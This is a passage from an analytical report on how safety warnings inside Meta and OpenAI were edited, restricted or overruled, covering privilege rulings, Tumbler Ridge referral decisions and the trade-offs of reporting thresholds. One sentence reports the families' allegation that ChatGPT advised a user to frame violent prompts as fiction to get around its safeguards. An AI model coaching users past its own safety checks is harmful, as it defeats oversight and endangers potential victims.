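| 23 October 2025 | D.C. Superior Court | The crime-fraud exception applies, so Meta must hand over all four documents |
| 5 January 2026 | D.C. Superior Court | The judge refuses to reconsider |
| 12 January 2026 | Federal court in California (magistrate judge) | The exception does not apply, but Meta must produce earlier versions of the underlying files |
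| 15 January 2026 | Los Angeles County Superior Court | The exception does not apply |
| 18 May 2026, unsealed in June | Federal court in California (magistrate judge) | Messages with lawyers about a slide deck stay privileged, but Meta must produce the original deck |
| 16 July 2026 | D.C. Court of Appeals | The court declines to overturn the Superior Court's orders |
| 25 August 2026 | Federal court in California (district judge) | Meta wrongly redacted parts of the July 2023 chat, because the lawyers were giving business advice |

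In the first ruling, Williams rejected two of the District's arguments before accepting the third. The District argued that Meta had lost its privilege by describing the documents poorly in its log of withheld material. It also argued that Meta had waived the privilege when an executive publicly denied burying research and when researchers testified about their work. Williams found that Meta had not waived the privilege, because neither the executive nor the researchers had disclosed any specific legal advice.

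She then turned to the crime-fraud exception. In D.C., the party invoking it must show probable cause that the client consulted a lawyer for help with a crime or fraud and misused the advice. Probable cause means that a reasonable person could believe this, a much lower standard than proof. Courts there also extend the exception to other misconduct that is "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". Williams reasoned that Meta was already facing the federal litigation when its lawyers told researchers to change their work, and that the lawyers did so specifically to limit Meta's liability. She therefore found probable cause to believe that Meta had "sought and heeded" advice to obscure its potential liability.

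Williams wrote in a footnote that the court concluded "only" that the District had shown probable cause, and that whether Meta had in fact acted on legal advice to commit a crime, fraud or misconduct "is not a question before the Court". Citing the order as a finding that Meta committed fraud or altered research overstates it.

Meta asked Williams to reconsider. She refused, saying that the company could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). She also turned down its request for an immediate appeal, this time saying that the messages were direct evidence of consumer fraud, the plaintiffs' law firm Beasley Allen reported in *Judge Blocks Meta's Bid to Hide Key Documents*.

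A week later Kang asked a narrower question: had the lawyers helped Meta to destroy or irreversibly alter evidence? He accepted that privilege would not protect such advice. But Meta confirmed that it still had the versions of the MYST files and the slides from before the lawyers' advice, and Kang ordered it to produce them. With both versions in hand, the plaintiffs could see every change for themselves. He left them free to try again if the earlier versions turned out not to exist. (Berman cites this ruling under a date of 5 June, though the same text appears in filings from January.)

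Kuhl's court in Los Angeles went further in Meta's favour. It held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice on the direction of future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. Plaintiffs may still tell a jury what the research found and that the company didn't publish it, but they can't reveal the legal advice behind those choices. Meta was presumably referring to the two California decisions when it said in January that state and federal courts had ruled in its favour, although the D.C. court had by then ruled against it twice.

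Kang's approach makes sense for a dispute about evidence, but it does little to protect a finding inside the company. In July 2023 the original slides were in an archive, where a court could order Meta to produce them years later, but the executives who could have used them were due to see the edited version. The approach also can't recover what a blocked or redesigned study would have found, because even if Meta keeps every draft of the original proposal, it never collected the answers teenagers would have given.

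In another ruling in May, apparently on the same deck, Kang ordered Meta to produce the original version but kept the employees' messages with lawyers confidential, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

Meanwhile Meta had asked the D.C. Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, an unusual order by which a higher court corrects a lower one before the case ends. The court refused on 16 July. It said it would step in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud, MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) reported. That test is very hard to meet, so the refusal doesn't mean the appeal judges would have reached Williams's conclusion themselves.

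The states eventually got the July 2023 chat by a simpler argument. Privilege covers only legal advice, and federal courts in California judge whether a communication qualifies by its main purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said at a hearing on 21 August that a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice. She would not let Meta use privilege to hide instructions from "a lawyer with a business hat on", according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She did protect one exhibit that consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion. Four days later, over protests from Meta's lawyer, she overruled Kang and lifted the redactions during the trial.

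Her reasoning could matter more for future cases than the crime-fraud rulings, because plaintiffs who rely on it don't have to show that anyone did anything wrong. It also makes it harder for a company to hide a research discussion by copying in a lawyer. But other judges may disagree. David Levine, a law professor quoted by Daily Journal, called the line between legal and business advice a "judgment call".

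The dispute soon spread beyond these documents. In March 2026 plaintiffs said they would seek sanctions because Meta had produced more than 73,841 documents months after the deadline for gathering facts, having first listed them as privileged (Atkins, 2026, *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log*). In September Gonzalez Rogers ordered the company to review its privilege claims on another 300 documents. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reported that the plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. The hats may have been a joke, and the 73,841 documents are better evidence of abuse because Meta itself gave up its claims to them. Still, a company reviewing millions of files will make many mistakes without intending to hide anything.

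### When an edit changes the finding

In the *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, argue to the D.C. Court of Appeals that what Meta's lawyers did was normal and useful. Lawyers routinely warn staff that a court may one day read their documents. They flag wording that presents one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion, or a note in which an engineer writes "this is negligence" without knowing what the law requires. An aggressive opponent could use either to mislead a jury.

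The groups also object that Williams's reasoning has no clear limit. Almost any advice on reducing legal risk could make a future case harder to prove, and so might count as obscuring liability. Companies that can't rely on confidentiality would ask their lawyers fewer questions, or their staff would write less down.

This second objection is strong. Williams did not identify any destroyed evidence, and part of her order refers only to advice "potentially clouding" Meta's conduct. She also ruled without the sworn statements Kang considered, in which employees denied destroying anything. A rule based on whether advice made liability harder to prove would cover much honest legal work.

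The groups are also right that drafts can be imprecise. Instagram's researchers wrote that the app made body image worse for one in three teenage girls, when the figure apparently described only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. A lawyer who insisted on adding that qualification would have made the sentence safer for Meta and more accurate. Arturo Béjar's figure for unwanted sexual advances nearly halved when he corrected the denominator. Reports of the Oakland trial also disagree about the 2023 slides. MLex and The Jerusalem Post report that teenagers saw content about suicide 1.5 times as often as adults, while Engadget reports 2.5 times.

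An edit can halve a number and still be a correction if it gives readers a more accurate idea of the harm. It also helps to know the reason for the edit, because a real error needs fixing whether or not anyone is suing.

The edits to Instagram's slides do badly on both counts. Lawyers replaced a statement that teenagers and parents "are worried about social media" with one that they "care deeply" about it. These statements differ, because people can care deeply about something without worrying about it, though Fogu told the court he thought they meant the same thing. If the lawyers doubted that parents were worried, the precise fix was to give the proportion who said they were in a survey, along with the question asked.

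The removal of the ratios is harder to judge, because a ratio can alarm people even when the underlying rate is tiny. If adults saw such a post once in every 100,000 views and teenagers saw one 1.5 times, an executive might reasonably have other priorities. A careful reviewer would therefore have asked for the underlying rates. Taking the ratio off the slide left the reader with less information, and the reason given in the instruction Palatino passed on was litigation exposure. Mosseri suggested that reviewers wanted to ensure accuracy, which is a sensible aim, but the lawyer's quoted words are about legal risk to two executives.

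Some of the standard advice that the business groups cite is also a problem when the product in dispute is still in use. One legal guide they quote recommends telling managers and employees to "stop writing memos or correspondence regarding the dispute". This is sensible after a finished event such as a warehouse fire, because new memos can't prevent it and may contain careless guesses. But when teenagers are still using the product, a memo about the lawsuit may also be a warning about the danger, and employees who follow the advice may not write it.

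### The virtual-reality research

The most serious allegations that lawyers interfered with research concern Meta's virtual-reality products, in which users can meet and talk to strangers. In September 2025 a group of current and former employees gave Congress documents that they said showed Meta suppressing research on children's safety. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, then testified before a Senate subcommittee. They alleged that Meta's lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on young users, and that the company avoided gathering evidence that children under 13 were using its headsets.

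One of the allegations, which The Washington Post reported that month, concerned an interview in Germany. A teenage boy told Meta's researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under 10, in virtual reality. According to Sattizahn, his boss ordered that the recording and the written record of the boy's statements be deleted.

Meta rejected the allegations. It said the employees had combined a few examples into a false story. It also said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its headset division on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being. As for the deleted material, it said privacy rules require companies to erase data they collect from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

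The number of studies shows that Meta did not ban the subject, but it doesn't show what lawyers did to individual reports. The privacy argument is better, since a company may well have to erase a recording that contains a young child's personal details, but it doesn't explain why the warning itself would have to be deleted. The researchers could have left out names, voices and locations and still written that a teenager reported adults propositioning a younger sibling. If Sattizahn's account is accurate, the company lost the part of the interview that it most needed. One family's story is a good reason to investigate how often this happens, although it can't show the frequency by itself.

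No court has tested most of this. The states planned to call Sattizahn in Oakland to testify that in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings, and Meta asked Gonzalez Rogers to exclude his conversations with them. She refused to exclude them all in advance, but she doubted whether research on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Facebook and Instagram. Kuhl had already restricted Sattizahn's testimony in a Los Angeles trial. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that if a lawyer privately told a researcher to change a report and the company issued the revised version, privilege might keep the lawyer's message secret, but the researcher could still tell the jury what the original report contained.

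### Who can read the research, and who is left to defend it

A finding can also pass every review intact and then reach very few people. Mosseri testified that after Haugen's leak in 2021, Instagram moved the people working on sensitive research about teenagers into a single team and reduced access to the information across the company. The Washington Post's report on the virtual-reality documents describes how Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children and harassment, about six weeks after Haugen's disclosures began. According to the documents, researchers could lower the risk by involving lawyers, so that privilege might cover the work, or by describing their findings more vaguely.

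Firms have decent reasons to limit access to their research. Interviews with teenagers about self-harm contain very private information that most employees don't need to see. Meta can also point out, as its data analyst did before the Tennessee jury, that people have misread leaked slides. A specialist team may do better research than a dozen product teams running their own surveys.

The restriction causes problems even if everyone means well. An engineer who designs Instagram's comments needs to know that insulting comments upset people far more often than they break a rule. If she can't open the survey, she depends on someone in the central team to realise that it bears on her work and send it to her. The restriction also leaves fewer readers who might notice that a summary has dropped an important number. Outsiders will learn less from leaks, their main alternative to litigation, because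 the next employee who wants to expose a problem will be able to open fewer files than Haugen could. Mosseri's testimony doesn't establish how many people lost access, so the size of these effects is unknown.

A company can share a report with every employee and still drop its recommendations if the people who would argue for them have gone. The best-known case at Facebook is the breakup of the civic integrity team, which worked on election misinformation and related harms and included Haugen. Facebook disbanded the team in December 2020, shortly after the US election. Haugen said this was when she stopped trusting the company to invest enough in safety. Facebook said it had moved the staff into a larger safety organisation so that their work could apply to more of its products.

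Both accounts may be partly true. Spreading specialists across a company can get their ideas into more products, but each specialist then has a new manager with different priorities, and there may be no one responsible for the old team's unfinished recommendations. Fogu's slides illustrate the risk, since by his account the data reached Mosseri only because the people who had included it were still around to insist on it. An investigator could test Facebook's explanation by listing the recommendations the civic integrity team had open in November 2020 and finding out who took over each one.

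## Who receives a warning and who may decide

A finding that survives editing still has to reach someone who can act on it. People in a company may be able to advise on a product decision, delay it, block it or make it. The difference matters when a warning gets no reply, because someone who can only advise has no power to hold up the decision.

| Power | Example | Result if nobody replies |
|---|---|---|
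| Advise | A researcher recommends a warning for teenagers | The product stays as it is |
| Delay | A privacy reviewer can hold a launch for two weeks | The launch waits, then goes ahead |
| Block | A launch needs the security team's approval | The launch doesn't happen |
| Decide | An executive chooses whether to launch | Nothing happens until she chooses |

A decision right is the recognised authority to approve, block or delay an action. Someone who can only advise doesn't have one, however expert she is.

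Suppose a safety team that has no authority to block a launch emails a product manager to recommend postponing one. If he ignores the email, the launch goes ahead on schedule, and he never has to write down why he thought the team was wrong. If the launch needed the team's approval, he would have to persuade the team or find a senior executive to overrule it, and either would probably leave a record. This helps explain how the recommendations in Instagram's 2019 work plan could lapse without any known meeting at which someone rejected them.

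Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2025. After a study of heavy ChatGPT users, safety researchers considered prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. They weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and badly designed. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, MIT Media Lab's copy of a New York Times investigation. The colleagues may have been right about the study, but weak evidence can justify a precaution as minor as a reminder to take a break. The published account doesn't name anyone responsible for weighing the strength of the evidence against the burden of the precaution.

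Giving safety teams the power to block launches has drawbacks too. A team that gets blamed for harm but not for lost revenue or a delayed improvement will tend to block too many. The power can also mean little if the executive who wants the launch sets the team's budget. One compromise is to let a senior executive override the team, but only with a signed explanation.

### What ethics staff report about their authority

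Many people whose job is to raise ethical problems inside technology companies have told researchers that they rely on persuasion. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, call these employees "ethics owners". They argue that three beliefs common in Silicon Valley limit what ethics owners can do: that talented engineers can work out the right answer themselves, that problems have technical solutions, and that the market determines what a company can afford to fix. An ethics owner in such a company has to present a concern as a threat to the business, which works better for a looming scandal than for a harm that nobody outside the company has noticed.

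*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with workers responsible for bringing ethics into AI products. The workers described a gap between their companies' stated principles and what product teams did. Launch dates took priority, and ethical concerns were hard to express in the metrics that companies use to reward teams. Frequent reorganisations also separated the workers from colleagues whose trust they had earned. This is especially serious for people without decision rights, because a friendly relationship with a product manager usually doesn't survive a reorganisation, while a formal right to approve launches can. Raising concerns was also personally risky, particularly for workers from marginalised backgrounds.

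Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* and reached similar conclusions. Many practitioners said their employers acted mainly in response to outside pressure, such as bad press. The ability to veto an AI system was one of the main topics at a workshop where the researchers discussed the results with practitioners.

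These studies are small, and frustrated employees may be more eager than contented ones to be interviewed. The interviewees were also anonymous, so their employers couldn't respond to specific accounts. Like the leaked documents, the studies show how a warning can fail but not how often this happens.

### How a group can fail to act

When several people receive the same warning, each may assume that someone else will deal with it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom, then played a recording of another participant apparently having a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening.

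If five listeners each have a 31 percent chance of helping and act independently, the victim has about an 84 percent chance of getting help from at least one of them, almost the same as with one listener. One helper may be enough in an emergency. But many people in a company can raise an alarm and only a few can act on it, so an alarm achieves little unless one of those few regards the problem as theirs.

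Employees often have a reason to think that addressing a harm isn't their job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often felt that the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were outside their role or their power to address. Their systems combined components that many other people had built, so each engineer could sincerely regard the harm as someone else's responsibility.

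A group can also get used to a warning sign. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. From 1981, engineers examining used booster rockets found damage to the rubber rings that sealed the joints. The design did not allow for any such damage, but each time the engineers analysed it and concluded that the margin of safety was still acceptable, and flights continued. They then took each safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable.

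The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in unusually cold weather. NASA officials challenged this advice. Thiokol's managers conferred privately and reversed the recommendation, and the company sent NASA a signed statement in favour of launching. The engineers had no power to block the launch. Because NASA had asked for the new recommendation in writing, investigators at least knew who had signed it.

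Vaughan drew on the official inquiry's large archive and on interviews. She argued that the managers had followed the rules of an organisation whose idea of acceptable risk had gradually shifted, contrary to the common belief that they had knowingly risked lives to protect the schedule. One accident can't show how common such shifts are, and schedule pressure may have mattered more than she allowed.

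People who review alarming chatbot conversations could be even more vulnerable to this drift. NASA could recover the boosters and measure the damage, but a reviewer who reads hundreds of violent fantasies seldom learns what the writers did next, and may take the lack of news as a sign that such messages are harmless. There is no public evidence that this happened at OpenAI in 2025, and several employees were alarmed when its systems flagged a teenager in British Columbia.

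### The Tumbler Ridge warning

In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, Canada, spent several days describing scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the messages and OpenAI sent them to human reviewers. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

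OpenAI did close the account. A spokeswoman told the Journal that a police referral would have required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and that the activity didn't meet this standard. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canadian ministers that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The difference between risk and planning could matter, because someone can be dangerous without having typed out a plan. OpenAI later made its criteria more flexible to account for users who never mention the target, means or timing of an attack.

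Closing the account enforced OpenAI's rules but did little to protect anyone Van Rootselaar might attack. She also learned from the closure that the company had noticed. She opened another account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users didn't detect.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack. It found the other account once her name became public and gave that to the police too.

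In the same letter, dated 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to police if it found the account today. She promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the automated system's thresholds. In April, Sam Altman wrote to the town's residents that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

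O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that it began before the shooting. If the criteria were in force by the time of the shooting, the June account would have met them, but someone would have had to go back through old cases to find it. OpenAI has not said whether anyone did. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, seems to have seen the problem. In March he asked OpenAI to reassess whether each message it had flagged in the past year should be referred to the RCMP, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

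OpenAI now refers many more people to the police than it used to. According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of another Journal report, the company had typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, and some staff had pushed for more while the legal team argued for users' privacy. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a rate of over 800 a year. Growth in users may explain some of the increase, and the two figures may not cover the same kinds of case. But such a large increase suggests that OpenAI made few referrals before largely because it had chosen a high threshold.

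### Who made the decision

The victims' families and the company disagree about who turned down the recommendation. In September 2026, people who were at the school filed 30 complaints against OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

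The complaint makes that claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but doesn't know first-hand. British Columbia's lawsuit, filed the same month, also alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. But Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, so the suit doesn't independently support the newspaper's account.

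Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators report to him. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him instead, and that they set and apply the standards for referrals. He also denied that political or public relations considerations played any part.

Kwon's statement contradicts the allegation about Lehane but not the Journal's report that some employees urged a referral and leaders declined. Kwon didn't say who made the decision. By his account, the investigators and the lawyers answer to the same executive, who could settle a disagreement between them or delegate that decision to a subordinate.

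OpenAI's public descriptions of the process don't make clear who decides whether to notify the police. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes a system in which human reviewers who identify an imminent threat can report it to the police. That seems to let reviewers decide, yet in June 2025 employees who wanted a referral apparently had to ask their leaders. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI says that serious cases go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and that "we notify law enforcement" when there is an imminent and credible risk, but it doesn't name the role that makes the final decision.

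Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant killed at the school, alleges in an amended complaint filed on 8 December 2026 that OpenAI twice rejected the investigators' recommendation and that concern for its reputation and valuation influenced its decision. OpenAI denies that motive and says Altman was not involved, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*.

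No court has ruled on any of this, and it is unproved who made the decision, whether that person gave a written reason, whether there were one or two refusals, and whether anyone mentioned the company's image. These questions might be answered from internal messages, but not from the chat logs, which show what Van Rootselaar wrote and not what OpenAI's staff said about it. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and the company is contesting the order, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

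It is also uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. They might have treated a tip from OpenAI as nothing new, but they might also have intervened more firmly after learning that a young person with that history had described shootings over several days.

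### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to tell the police. US law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from a third person, but it makes exceptions for certain relationships. The families rely on one that California's Supreme Court recognised in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

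Stacey argues that OpenAI had a similar responsibility because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI's lawyers reply that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). They add that the therapist's duty concerns a serious threat against a readily identifiable person (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI says that more than 10,000 messages do not mention the school or any plaintiff.

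OpenAI seems to have the better argument under the existing rule. The families are asking the court to extend that rule, and they have a reasonable case. One reason to make therapists warn people is that they may be the only ones who know about a threat, and OpenAI's reviewers can be in the same position. But therapists know their patients, whereas a reviewer sees only text from a stranger, who may be writing a story. A duty for chatbot companies would therefore need its own definition of a serious threat.

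The company also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, as it does books and video games. Even if a court agrees that it protects what ChatGPT wrote, it isn't obvious why the same protection would cover a decision not to call the police.

In its defence, OpenAI says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The families allege that it also advised her to present violent prompts as fiction to get around the safeguards. The published figures don't separate her two accounts, but if many of the refusals came after June 2025, an automated system could have counted them as a warning sign even though no employee knew the new account was hers.

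Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on 3 December that the court papers quoting the chats could become public with narrow redactions. She is due to hear the motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027. OpenAI's position is consistent with Altman's apology, since a company can regret a choice that the law allowed.

### Why not report everyone who seems dangerous

OpenAI says it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a person or a family. People tell chatbots about rage, abuse and revenge fantasies partly because they can't tell anyone else, and they may stop if they expect the police to read what they write. An armed officer can make a mental-health crisis worse. A company with users around the world would also have to decide whether to report people to governments that jail their critics.

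False reports are also hard to avoid, because attackers are even rarer than the suicidal users OpenAI tried to count. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and 100 of them are planning an attack. Even an excellent automated filter, one that flags 99 of the 100 and only 0.01 percent of everyone else, would wrongly flag about 100,000 people, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. Suppose they confirm 90 percent of the real attackers and clear 99 percent of the others. That leaves about 89 attackers and 1,000 innocent people, so reporting all of them would produce about 11 false reports for each correct one.

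Reviewers might not do this well. Reviewing 100,000 conversations at ten minutes each would occupy eight people full-time for a year. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content. If hurried reviewers cleared only 95 percent of the innocent people, 5,000 would still be reported, and fewer than one report in 50 would be correct.

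Even with good reviewers, the company has to choose which of the remaining 1,089 people to report. Suppose 60 of them described a specific target or time, and 40 of those are real attackers. The other 1,029 wrote something worrying but vague, and 49 of them are real attackers.

| Who the company reports | Attackers reported | Innocent people reported | Attackers missed | Extra false reports per extra attacker |
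|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with specific plans | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0.5 |
| Everyone left after human review | 89 | 1,000 | 11 | 20 |
| Everyone the filter flags | 99 | 100,000 | 1 | 9,900 |

Whether to report someone depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the chance that a person is a real attacker, *B* the average harm that a correct report prevents, and *C* the average harm that a false report causes. Reporting someone does more good than harm when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*).

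If a correct report prevents 99 times as much harm as a false one causes, the company should report anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of being an attacker. That includes people with vague messages, whose chance is about 5 percent. If the ratio is only nine to one, the threshold rises to 10 percent and the company should report only people with specific plans, even though the evidence about each person is the same. Reporting every flag is wrong under either ratio, because the people reviewers would have cleared have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being attackers.

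The ratio can be as low as nine to one, even for something as terrible as a mass shooting, because *B* is the harm that a report prevents on average, and many correct reports prevent nothing. Sometimes the police can't find the person, lack grounds to act or, as in Tumbler Ridge, already know about her. If one correct report in ten stops an attack, reporting the people with vague messages would produce about 200 false reports for each attack stopped. Many people would accept that, unless the police visits often went badly.

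### Who sets the threshold

Whoever chooses the threshold puts a value on *B* and *C*, even if nobody writes the numbers down. Investigators who have read the messages may think mostly about the possible victims, while privacy lawyers may think more about the people the company would wrongly report. The engineer who tunes the automated filter also has some control over the threshold, because reviewers never see the conversations the filter doesn't flag.

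A company may weigh these harms differently from the public. A false report can bring it angry users and bad headlines, while a missed attacker does it little harm unless someone discovers the chats. A company that considered only its own interests would report very few people if it faced no liability for missed attacks, and far too many if it were liable for every missed attack but never for a false report. The allegation about Lehane, though unproved, matters because a public relations team's job is to think about harm to the company, which makes it a poor choice to weigh harm to strangers. Moving the decision to investigators or lawyers wouldn't fully solve the problem, since they work for the same company. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are those who profit from them.

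Eby wants a national threshold in Canada for when AI companies must alert the authorities. A legislature can consider victims and innocent users together, and a threshold would give companies less discretion to put their own interests first. But governments have their own bias, because voters are more likely to blame a minister for a massacre than for a thousand needless police visits.

US law already removes most of this discretion for child sexual abuse material. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, another copy of the New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for such material "as required by law" when the company wasn't yet searching chats for signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse for this material in the first half of 2026. That is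 about 700 a day, compared with roughly two police referrals a day in the third quarter. The rule would be hard to copy for violence. Possessing child sexual abuse material is itself a crime, so a reviewer can often recognise a reportable case from the file alone, but most violent writing is legal and its meaning depends on the writer's intent.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with data on how it detects and responds to such cases. So far it has given no breakdown of its more than 200 referrals by outcome or place, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Without knowing how many of those people the police judged dangerous, outsiders can't tell whether the new threshold is too high or too low.

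## How safety changes are weighed against growth and revenue

Many of the features that expose people to harm also keep them coming back. Making an app safer for everyone can therefore lose a company a lot of business, while reporting a dangerous user to the police loses it almost none. This is why companies usually estimate how a safety change would affect growth and revenue before they decide on it.

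### How a company tests a change

A team that wants to change Instagram's feed normally starts with an A/B test lasting a few weeks. The team picks a target metric, the number it hopes to improve, such as the share of people who say the app made them feel worse about themselves. It also tracks guardrail metrics, such as daily users, time spent and revenue, which the change must not worsen by more than a set amount. The team then presents the results at a meeting, where managers approve the change, reject it or ask for another version.

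Guardrails prevent some bad decisions. Without them, a team that cared only about bullying could eliminate it by making comments so tedious to write that people stopped writing them. Companies can also set guardrails for safety, to stop a team from getting more clicks by showing people more harmful posts.

Meta had safety guardrails, but they were apparently looser for teenagers. In the school districts' brief, posted by the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2025), lawyers cite a technical document that let a change to the ranking algorithm worsen safety by up to 0.24 percent for teenagers but only 0.1 percent for the general population. Meta's own expert witness conceded it was "intuitively plausible" that this protected teenagers less than it should. Meta may have had a statistical reason, since a test includes fewer teenagers and so measures effects on them less precisely. But if 20 changes in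 a row used the whole allowance, safety would be about 5 percent worse for teenagers and 2 percent worse for the general population.

### Why a small loss can outweigh a large benefit

Suppose a company tests a safety change on 2 million teenagers for a month and compares them with 2 million who don't get it. The teenagers normally spend 50 minutes a day on the app, and the change cuts this by 0.3 percent, or nine seconds. With groups this large, the company can usually tell even a nine-second drop from chance.

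Now suppose the change also prevents a tenth of the cases of some serious harm, such as an eating disorder that puts a teenager in hospital, and that one teenager in 10,000 normally suffers this harm each year. The company would expect about 17 cases in the group without the change and 15 in the group with it. Chance alone often produces a bigger gap than that, and the company doesn't have the hospital records anyway. Yet if 100 million teenagers use the app, the change would prevent 1,000 cases a year.

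Managers weighing a safety change would see a precise figure for the loss and a benefit that looks like zero. They could treat the benefit as unknown and use their judgement, but then they would have to defend a guess against that figure. Good test results can also outweigh doubts that nobody has quantified, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-4o update in April 2025.

A company can partly solve this problem by measuring something more common that tends to come before the harm. A survey can detect a change in how many teenagers feel bad about their bodies long before a change in eating disorders would be detectable. Meta did this kind of research for some of the proposals below, so a lack of data can't explain every rejection.

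### Private accounts for teenagers

In autumn 2019, Meta interviewed Instagram users in Los Angeles about unwanted contact from strangers. Almost all thought younger users should start with private accounts, and the lead researcher recommended this for every teenager. Managers then asked the growth team, which works to attract and keep users, what Meta would lose by making the change. Someone on that team wrote that the change would "likely smash engagement".

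By the following spring, the growth team had estimated that Meta would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year with private accounts. Meta also had an internal estimate that private accounts would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. If both were right, Meta would have prevented about 1,300 unwanted interactions in the first year for each teenage user it lost.

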